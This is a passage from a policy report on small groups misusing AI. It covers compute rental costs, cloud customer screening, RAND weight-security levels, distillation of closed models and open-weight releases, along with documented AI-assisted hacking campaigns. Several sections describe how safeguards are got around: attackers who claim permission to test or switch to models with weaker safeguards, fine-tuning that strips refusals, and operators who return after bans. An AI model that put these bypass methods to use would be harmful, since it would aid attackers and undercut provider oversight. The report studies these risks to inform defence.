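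Renting a suitable machine is much easier. In July 2026, Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 Nvidia H100s in four linked servers for $64 an hour. That is about $1,500 a day, or $46,000 for 30 days, while buying the chips would cost almost $1.3 million at Zhang's figure of $40,000 each. The $64 is a spot price, for spare machines that Hyperstack can take back at any time. The model was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started, though Hyperstack has an interest in making the job look easy. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the team behind vLLM, a program for running models, gives the minimum as one server with eight Nvidia B300s, which can barely hold the model, or 16 B200s.

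### How far one consumer card trails the frontier

Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, perform as well as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch set the limit at 40 billion parameters because the card's memory must also hold other data, including a running record of the conversation, which Epoch assumed would be about 8,000 tokens long. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish, and by the same arithmetic, a record that long would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

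The average lag was a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, about six months on an index that combines several tests, and over twelve months on LM Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% the following July.

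Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since user preferences are harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. None of the four measures tests whether a model can finish a long task by itself, and the larger open models fell furthest behind on such tasks in AISI's hacking tests.

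Epoch's data end in August 2025, but AI Engineer (2026) summarises a more recent forecast, which Ahmad Osman gave in a 2026 conference talk. He expects a model as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to fit on one 32-gigabyte card by late 2027, and calls that conservative. One-card models would then be about a year and a half behind GLM-5.2, and nearly two years behind the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on AISI's short hacking tasks. This is one person's guess, but it suggests the lag for difficult practical work may be well over a year.

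Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that any capability at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. That may be right for answering questions, but the evidence is too thin to support it for long attacks that a model carries out unaided. The lag also has little bearing on a group that can spend $1,500 on a day's rental, because that group can use the large models now.

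### Advice and large operations

Someone who only wants advice, such as a would-be poisoner who needs instructions and some help with a failed experiment, needs very little compute. Thunder Compute, another cloud company, lists Kimi K3 through hosting services at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. A thousand questions of 2,000 tokens each, with answers of 1,000 tokens, would cost $21. If a chip shortage raised the price a hundredfold, the bill would be $2,100, still a small part of the budget for most plots.

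Running many AI agents for weeks is different. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose each agent writes an average of 20 tokens a second, day and night, for 30 days. (The rate is invented, and real agents vary a lot.)

| Use | Tokens written | Cost at $15 per million | Cost if the price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
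| 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 1 million | $15 | $1.50 |
| One agent for 30 days | 52 million | $780 | $78 |
| 1,000 agents for 30 days | 52 billion | $780,000 | $78,000 |
| 10,000 agents for 30 days | 520 billion | $7.8 million | $780,000 |

These figures exclude the cost of the text that agents read, which could easily double the bill. At current prices, a small group could afford to run a thousand agents for a month if it spent much of its money on them, but not ten thousand.

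A group that hosts the model itself, so that no provider sees its requests, is again limited by memory. Hyperstack's 32 chips could handle at most 49 requests at once. They had room for about 140,000 tokens of conversation in total, or fewer than 3,000 per request, which is very little for an agent. Running a thousand agents at once would take 21 such clusters, or 672 chips, and cost about $970,000 a month. Hyperstack was demonstrating that the model would run on older chips. Newer chips and better settings could serve many more agents per chip, but the group would need an engineer able to set this up.

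Controlling compute can limit the size of an operation, but how much that helps depends on the crime. A gang that wants to attack ten thousand companies at once, or hold personal conversations with a million fraud victims, gains a great deal from scale. Limiting compute would do little to stop a gang with a single target, since one run of AISI's simulated network attack cost between about $1 and $85. The limit hardly matters for biological weapons, because the slow and difficult part is the laboratory work.

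### Falling prices and stolen accounts

A limit that depends on price weakens as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks in fields such as mathematics and software engineering has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $780,000 operation would cost between $78,000 and $156,000 next year. Epoch AI reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold over the two years to March 2025, which averages at least about threefold a year.

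The price per token can exaggerate the saving, because newer models write more before they answer. Epoch found that reasoning models' average output length was growing fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* avoids this by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark. But most benchmark tasks are much shorter than a month-long operation, so the cost of running agents may fall at a different rate.

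Hardware is improving at running AI agents in particular. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Restricting the number of chips sold does not prevent this gain.

A small group may therefore be able to afford to run a model of any fixed level of ability at scale within a year or two. This makes cost a poor basis for a permanent limit, though falling prices also let defenders run more agents to find and repair flaws.

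Stolen cloud accounts are a more immediate problem, because a group using them spends someone else's money, and its own budget no longer limits the size of its operation. Criminals have long used such accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and they can run models on them too.

Running the 21 clusters on a stolen account would add about $32,000 a day to the victim's bill. A start-up that normally spends $1,000 a day should notice quickly. A very large company might overlook the extra cost for longer, but its accounts are harder to break into. Cloud companies also usually cap how many chips an account can rent without approval. Stolen accounts suit short bursts of work better than an operation that has to run undisturbed for weeks. But a thief with many accounts could move from one to the next, since agents, unlike the chips in a training run, can mostly work separately. Spending alerts and default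 caps would reduce this risk cheaply, and customers would want them anyway.

### Customer checks and workload monitoring

Cloud companies could screen the customers who rent their chips and the work those customers run. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, proposed this in an interview that the United States Studies Centre describes, and he called the second kind of screening "know your process". The Centre's example is a provider that assesses whether a computation is producing a formula for a medicine or training a cyber weapon.

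In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have covered foreign accounts of any size and required companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule, and Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement.

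The export rule of November 2026 indirectly forces some checks, because overseas data centres now have to find out where their largest customers are headquartered. Even the gang with 672 chips would fall below the rule's threshold of about 750 H100s. The 2024 draft would have covered smaller orders, but not those from Americans.

An identity check on a small order would give the provider the customer's name, means of payment, number of chips and hours of use. Hardly any of this distinguishes a criminal from a student. A Hyperstack customer who rents 32 chips to run Kimi K3 would look ordinary, because the company publishes step-by-step instructions for doing so.

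The checks would still help. A criminal would have to use a false identity or recruit someone with a clean record, and either could fail. Police investigating an attack would have a customer record to start with. For large orders, a provider could ask what the chips are for and refuse a customer with no plausible answer. But a group that wanted 672 chips could rent 32 from each of 21 companies. This check would work only if providers compared their records, which would mean sharing information about many innocent customers.

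A provider could learn more by monitoring the work itself, but its customers would lose much more privacy. Without reading a customer's data, the provider can measure how hard the chips are working and how much data moves between them. This may show that somebody is training a model rather than running one. These measurements can't distinguish work on a medicine from work on a poison, because the arithmetic is the same for both. To do that, the provider would have to read the customer's data, and hospitals, law firms and newspapers rent machines on the understanding that nobody will. Some chips can also encrypt their memory so that the cloud company can't read it. A government that required inspection would have to ban this encryption or require a way around it.

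### Ball's objection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) doubts that controlling compute is a suitable way to limit domestic misuse. He argues that export controls work by denying chips to foreign rivals, and that it would be senseless for a government to deny chips to its own economy. The government would have to let people use the chips and monitor what they do with them, for example through a component on each chip that examines its computations.

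Ball grants that this would free developers of open-weight models from any duty to monitor copies they no longer control. But he thinks the drawbacks are too great, because the component would be at least a government-mandated security flaw in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a way for the state to watch all the computing done on those chips. He points to Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, partly through access that the law required for police wiretaps. He also expects such monitoring to drive some AI use into an underground market, because people can already run sophisticated models on their own machines.

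The best reply is that a government can check customers without altering the chips. A cloud company already takes payment from its customers and can disconnect them, so asking who they are doesn't create a new way to access their data. Sastry and colleagues' exemption for small-scale computing would also protect most private users. As for the underground market, a home computer can run one modest model well, but anyone who wants to run a thousand agents on a model the size of Kimi K3 needs hundreds of data-centre chips. Those are hard to assemble in secret, and renting them means dealing with a company that can ask who the customer is.

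This answers Ball on large rentals, where an identity check is little trouble for honest customers, but not on workload monitoring, because a cloud company that reads its customers' data creates much the same danger as a chip that does. It also doesn't cover small users. Someone who wants advice from a 40-billion-parameter model can run it on a gaming card at home without identifying themselves to a cloud company.

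## Keeping closed weights from being stolen or copied

Someone with a gaming graphics card at home can run only models they can download, and the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Their developers can screen requests, ban users, repair a model's safeguards for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to someone running a stolen copy of the weights.

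### What a developer can do while it holds the weights

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of rule-breaking, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer Claude, so it is a poor measure of how many of those users were dangerous.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, most with links to state programmes or institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. They weren't small groups in the sense used here, but their cases show what a provider can see and how much it can stop.

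In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked an application for research funding. The proposed work could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that resold Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where it isn't available. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days, and the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude refused.

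The classifiers had more success with a researcher planning bird flu experiments, whom they restricted to two of Anthropic's weaker models. The company judges that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. But in about an hour, its much stronger Opus 5 model drafted a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the research had a legitimate purpose and focused on weakening the virus. They also left two projects on venoms and toxins largely unhindered, since Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

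Anthropic chose these cases itself and has an interest in showing that its monitoring works, although the operator's quick return doesn't make the monitoring look good. The company concludes that classifiers can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions, and that it should offer its most advanced biological help only to users it has vetted. Vetting would probably be a bigger obstacle for a lone attacker than for a state laboratory, which can supply real credentials.

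Criminals can also disguise themselves as legitimate customers. One group that Anthropic investigated used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning users also doesn't remove what they have already made. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. By the time the company banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

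### RAND's Security Levels

All these powers depend on nobody stealing the weights. RAND defined a Security Level (SL) for each of its five classes of attacker, the protection a developer needs to likely stop that class.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, software updates and login checks |
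| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | Very few people with access, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
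| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation, including measures that were not yet feasible in 2024 |

Small groups belong in the first three classes, so SL3 is the most important level for defending against them. They fall far short of the top class, which has about a thousand experts who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. SL2 would stop many criminals, but it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers among the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level.

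RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways of attacking a developer, from deceiving its staff to a military takeover. It then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. It gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, and the most capable states more than 80%. These figures assume an average technology company with only basic protection, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states, so the estimates are somewhat more dependable for small groups.

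Even so, a level describes the chance of stopping one operation, and many groups might try. If 20 groups each had an independent 5% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts to steal weights aren't independent, because a company that detects one can fix the weakness it exploited before the next. But one success may be enough, since the thief can share the weights with everyone else.

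RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turned this level into a detailed standard. Its 262 security controls, adapted from a catalogue by the American standards agency NIST, address the 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers most feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a company could introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months.

Under SL3, as RAND described it in 2024, a company keeps all the weights in a few places so that it has less to guard. Staff use the model through software that makes the weights file hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, so bribing a single employee isn't enough. The company watches for unusual activity, checks its suppliers and pays outside experts to test its defences, including against a dishonest employee. It also has two independent layers of defence, so that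 one mistake doesn't expose the weights.

### How long a large file takes to leave

The weights of a leading model take up so much space that a thief needs time to copy them over a network:

transfer time = file size ÷ transfer speed

Kimi K3's weights are already public, but their 1.4 terabytes are a reasonable example of the size of a leading model. The table compares them with the weights of a 20-gigabyte model that fits on one gaming graphics card.

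| Speed | 1.4 terabytes | 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 3.9 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 1.6 days | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 16 days | 5.6 hours |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 162 days | 2.3 days |

A company is much more likely to notice a transfer that takes 16 days than one that takes an afternoon, so SL4 limits the output rate. It does this in hardware, where an intruder who controls the software can't simply remove the limit. The limit need not hurt customers much, because text is small. A 1,000-token answer is about 4.5 kilobytes, so one megabyte per second is enough for more than 200 answers per second. A large service would need a higher total, but it could set a separate limit for each group of machines.

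A model's file size gives little protection to a company that doesn't limit or monitor its outgoing data. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion gang took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and at another company they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The calculation also assumes the file leaves over a network. A portable drive can hold 1.4 terabytes, so RAND's security levels also include guards, searches for unauthorised devices and a ban on bringing devices near the weights.

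The methods used to build a model are harder to contain than its weights, because an engineer can remember many of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of stealing this knowledge and recommend dividing it up so that few people know all of it. A small group would gain much less from the methods than from the weights, because it would still have to pay to train a model.

### Security at OpenAI and Anthropic

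On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the claim. The Financial Times also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

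Neither company appears to have disputed the rating directly. OpenAI said security was a priority and it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced state attacks. In an August risk report, it had acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

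Press accounts are too optimistic in interpreting the rating to mean that the companies can keep out criminals but not states if the companies are below SL3, the level meant to stop both gangs and insiders. An employee with a grievance wouldn't need a state's money or hackers to steal the weights, so Anthropic's admission about insiders is at least as relevant to small groups as the warnings about China.

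Contractors are another weak point. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of the model's limited release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the breach as part of a recent cluster of incidents at Anthropic.

The group reportedly gained access to the model but not to its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off.

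The best-known leaks of weights also came through people with authorised access. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the file publicly online. RAND counts this as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It says a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024, is arguably a second case. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak matters much to a small group now, because far better models are free to download. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders, so better defences around its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

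### If a state steals the weights

A state might steal weights that small groups could not, and those groups might then get them from the state. American data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage in 2025, according to a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI described in TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Officials and data-centre operators told the consultancy about one attack in which intellectual property was stolen from a leading company, which they did not name. The stolen property may not have included weights.

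Newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek article on the December report, notes that the assessments rate the companies' defences and do not find that anyone has stolen a model. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND warns that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

A state that stole a leading model would have good reasons to keep it secret. Publishing it would help rival states and criminals at home, and would reveal the theft. But states can fail to keep secrets, as happened in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, other attackers had used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers and demanded payment.

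A leak of this kind would help small groups only if it happened before an equally good open-weight model appeared. Recent lags suggest that open models often take four to ten months to catch up, so if a state kept its stolen copy secure for a year, a later leak might add little to what small groups could already download. The danger is greater for abilities that open models are slow to match, such as carrying out the hardest hacking tasks.

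Stopping the most capable states from stealing weights would be very expensive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that divides a data centre into separate parts and uses one-way data links. RAND says it could be built with existing technology. But the design limits outside connections and physical access and keeps the software fixed, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security rather than general service. A company that updates its model often and sells it to millions of people would find those limits hard to accept.

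### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, copies some of that other model's ability without access to its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, because a small model that learns from a large one is cheaper to run. The dispute is over companies that secretly distil a competitor's models.

Anthropic says it has detected such campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026, and it gives figures for five of them:

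| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Of the other two, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, apparently to collect the exchanges. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

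A limit on each account would not have stopped these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, a volume a busy software company might also send. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. To detect such campaigns, Anthropic has to find connections between accounts, and it now makes some suspicious users prove their identity.

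The volumes are large enough to matter. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of training text (an invented average), Alibaba would have collected about 151 billion tokens. That is far too little to train a leading model from scratch, but about 1,500 times the amount in the earlier fine-tuning example. The benefit could be much smaller, because the companies used many of the exchanges to grade or clean other data.

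Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. That makes the allegation plausible, but it doesn't show how good Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models would have been without Claude. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Its account only partly supports the claim by White House adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot distilled Fable 5. Anthropic describes Moonshot's traffic in detail for only one ten-day period, and nearly all the requests in that period went to Anthropic's Opus models.

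The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the allegation in Kimi K3's low score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which block advanced hacking requests in ordinary use. A company that copied the public service would therefore get few examples of this skill, which could explain why Kimi K3 does so well on general tests and so much worse on this one.

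The scores could also fit a case in which distillation contributed little, since Moonshot might have built a good general model by itself and be further behind on the hardest hacking tasks. Anthropic's research also complicates The Decoder's explanation, because it found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the exchanges hardly mention them. Perhaps general reasoning carries over and makes a model somewhat better at hacking, while expert skill requires direct examples. Settling this would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the developers have the data to do that for their own models.

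Z.ai seems to have thought direct examples were worth having. Anthropic says the company tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. One developer's safeguards therefore can't keep a skill from being copied if a competitor's model has the same skill and weaker safeguards.

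Distillation matters for small groups mainly because several of these companies publish their weights. A gang doesn't have to run thousands of fake accounts if it can download a model from a company that did. The original developer's safeguards don't carry over to the new model, and banning the accounts afterwards doesn't remove what it has learned.

Restricting access to a model makes it harder to distil as well as to misuse. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. But restricting access also keeps such models from many people who could use them to defend their own systems. The US government is also considering penalties for companies that copy models. *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses a White House memorandum and a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and argues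 that both leave gaps. Penalties might discourage a company with business in the United States from distilling the next model, but they could not undo the release of a distilled model it had already published.

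## What changes once weights are published

When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July 2026, it gave up most of its control over the model. The company can still screen and ban customers of its own service, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. If it finds a flaw in the model's safeguards, it can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it.

### Which controls end and which remain

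Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button", because people can copy and share the weights indefinitely. Taking down the file stops only later downloads from that page, and releasing a safer successor doesn't change the copies already in circulation. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot scaled down the hacking abilities of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but anyone who saved the original K3 can keep using it.

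| Control | Closed weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | The developer screens all of them | Only companies that host the model can, if they choose to |
| Banning a user | Ends that person's access unless they open another account | The user can try another host or run a private copy |
| Repairing a safeguard | Protects every user's session at once | Reaches only people who install the new version |
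| Withdrawing the model | Ends everyone's access | Ends new downloads from one site |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can sometimes talk their way past it | Anyone with the file can remove it |
| Leaving knowledge out of the model | Lasts | Lasts until someone trains the model further |

A developer can also publish its weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce. They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A licence would do even less to deter a gang already planning a crime.

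A downloaded model still refuses harmful requests, because the training that teaches it to refuse changes its weights. Further training can undo this. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reduced the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to about 1% for less than $200. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other tasks, and very large models are harder to modify. But a group doesn't have to modify a model itself, because other people share models whose refusals they have already removed.

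People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that fine-tuning or compressing a model can do this without reducing its performance, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company that adapts a model for customer service might therefore not notice that the safeguards are weaker.

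Companies that host open models keep some of the control that developers lose. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so many will pay a hosting company, which can check requests, keep records and ban customers. Sites where developers publish weights can also remove modified models that break their rules, but Hugging Face, the main site, had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, far too many to test one by one.

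These controls work only if every host applies them. A single company in a permissive country could offer K3 without refusals to anyone with an account, including people who could not set up the servers themselves.

### What Kimi K3 can do

Just before Moonshot published K3's weights, the UK's AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking ability. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, using 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

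The most serious result an attacker can achieve is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever code the attacker wants. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. A model that succeeded about 7% of the time could fail all 41 by bad luck, but K3 is clearly well behind the strongest models.

K3 did better on AISI's simulated company network, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four closed models already available to the public had also completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

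UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network they tested it on had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal. They call their results preliminary and say the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their overall rating of K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than their ratings of other models.

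One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $3,000 at K3's listed input price, which many small groups could afford. But each failed attempt against a real company might alert somebody.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures the models' ability rather than the help an ordinary customer would get. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. A criminal who can't get past the American safeguards may therefore find K3 more useful, despite its lower scores.

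These scores are for K3 as Moonshot trained it, but somebody with the weights could fine-tune it for hacking. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be better at biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. Testing a model after such fine-tuning gives a better idea of what a small group could eventually get from it once it is published.

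### What attackers have done with open models

As of August 2026, TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hackers, had recorded no incidents involving K3. Its researchers believe K3 costs too much for hackers to run. They say Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek's models, which are cheaper, easy to customise and less likely to refuse, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

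The clearest case that may involve a small group is the theft of customer data from several South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, and asked Claude where to sell the data. Shinhan Bank said the theft affected about 25,000 of its customers.

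CrowdStrike thinks the attacker may be a 26-year-old man in southern China. The age comes from a CV the suspect asked Claude to write, so it could be false. A man who answered the phone number CrowdStrike found said he knew nothing about the attacks, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). Still, the evidence suggests one person with a free tool and inexpensive models could break into several financial companies within a few weeks.

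Later in October, an espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the program again ran mostly on DeepSeek. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got into nine of the organisations. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. The hackers entered one Greek government body using login keys from an old data export they already had, so that attack is poor evidence of what a newcomer could do with the same model.

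Cost helps explain why hackers choose DeepSeek. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the agents that planned the attack read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for a run on its simulated network. At the per-token cost of AISI's runs, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Opus 4.6. K3 would cost $4,200 at its listed price, before any discount for text the model reads repeatedly. A gang might pay that for one valuable target, but 200 such intrusions would cost $840,000 with K3 and about $3,300 with V4-Pro. TeamT5's explanation is therefore more convincing for large campaigns than for single attacks.

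It isn't clear how much publishing the weights contributed to any of these attacks. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the hackers used that service or a private copy. If they used the service, DeepSeek could have watched for the attacks and banned the accounts. Help Net Security also describes a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, with the model running on the attackers' own server. If the weights were stored on that server, no provider could have cut the attackers off, but the server may only have sent requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

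Attackers also get a lot of help from closed models. CrowdStrike studied four other groups active between May and August 2026, all of which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got round the safeguards of commercial models, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026). One stole login details from health organisations in Argentina. Another, in Indonesia, broke into several government websites even though the attacker had so little technical skill that they sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep trying.

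The groups often told the models that they had permission to test the systems they were attacking. They also switched between models to exploit differences in safeguards, and mostly used older versions, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. ARTEX can work with models from many companies, so a ban by one provider may only make an attacker switch to another model, which will always be possible as long as capable open models exist.

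CrowdStrike could study these four groups because they had left their files open on the internet. More careful criminals who run models privately would be much harder to find, so the known cases probably understate the use of downloaded models and may also make attackers look less competent than they are.

The attacks used existing hacking techniques to exploit common, known weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. AI made the work faster and let the attackers try more targets. CrowdStrike thinks that within a year, unskilled attackers could run campaigns as large as those of organised criminals or state-linked groups, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in the judgement behind this forecast, that AI agents are making basic break-ins a commodity.

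All these cases involve hacking, so they don't show whether terrorists have got useful help with weapons from a modified open model. K3's test results don't show that either. The case for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of published models therefore depends on what such a model could do, not on known attacks.

ARTEX shows that withdrawing code after release achieves little. Its author took the code down in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

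### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since anyone with the weights can remove refusals, a developer may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material that might help someone make a biological weapon. They found that material by searching for a list of terms and having a classifier check the documents that contained them. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

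The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge a model already has.

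This is a large improvement, but the cost of compute wouldn't stop anyone from going further. By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, the longest attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly $22 of compute at $2.50 per H100-hour. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text, or about 225 million words, would be harder, and a novice might not know which texts were accurate.

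Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material in a prompt or in search results, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. A person who had the right scientific papers could therefore ask such a model to explain them. Finding the papers would still be a real obstacle for a novice, but a small one for a trained biologist.

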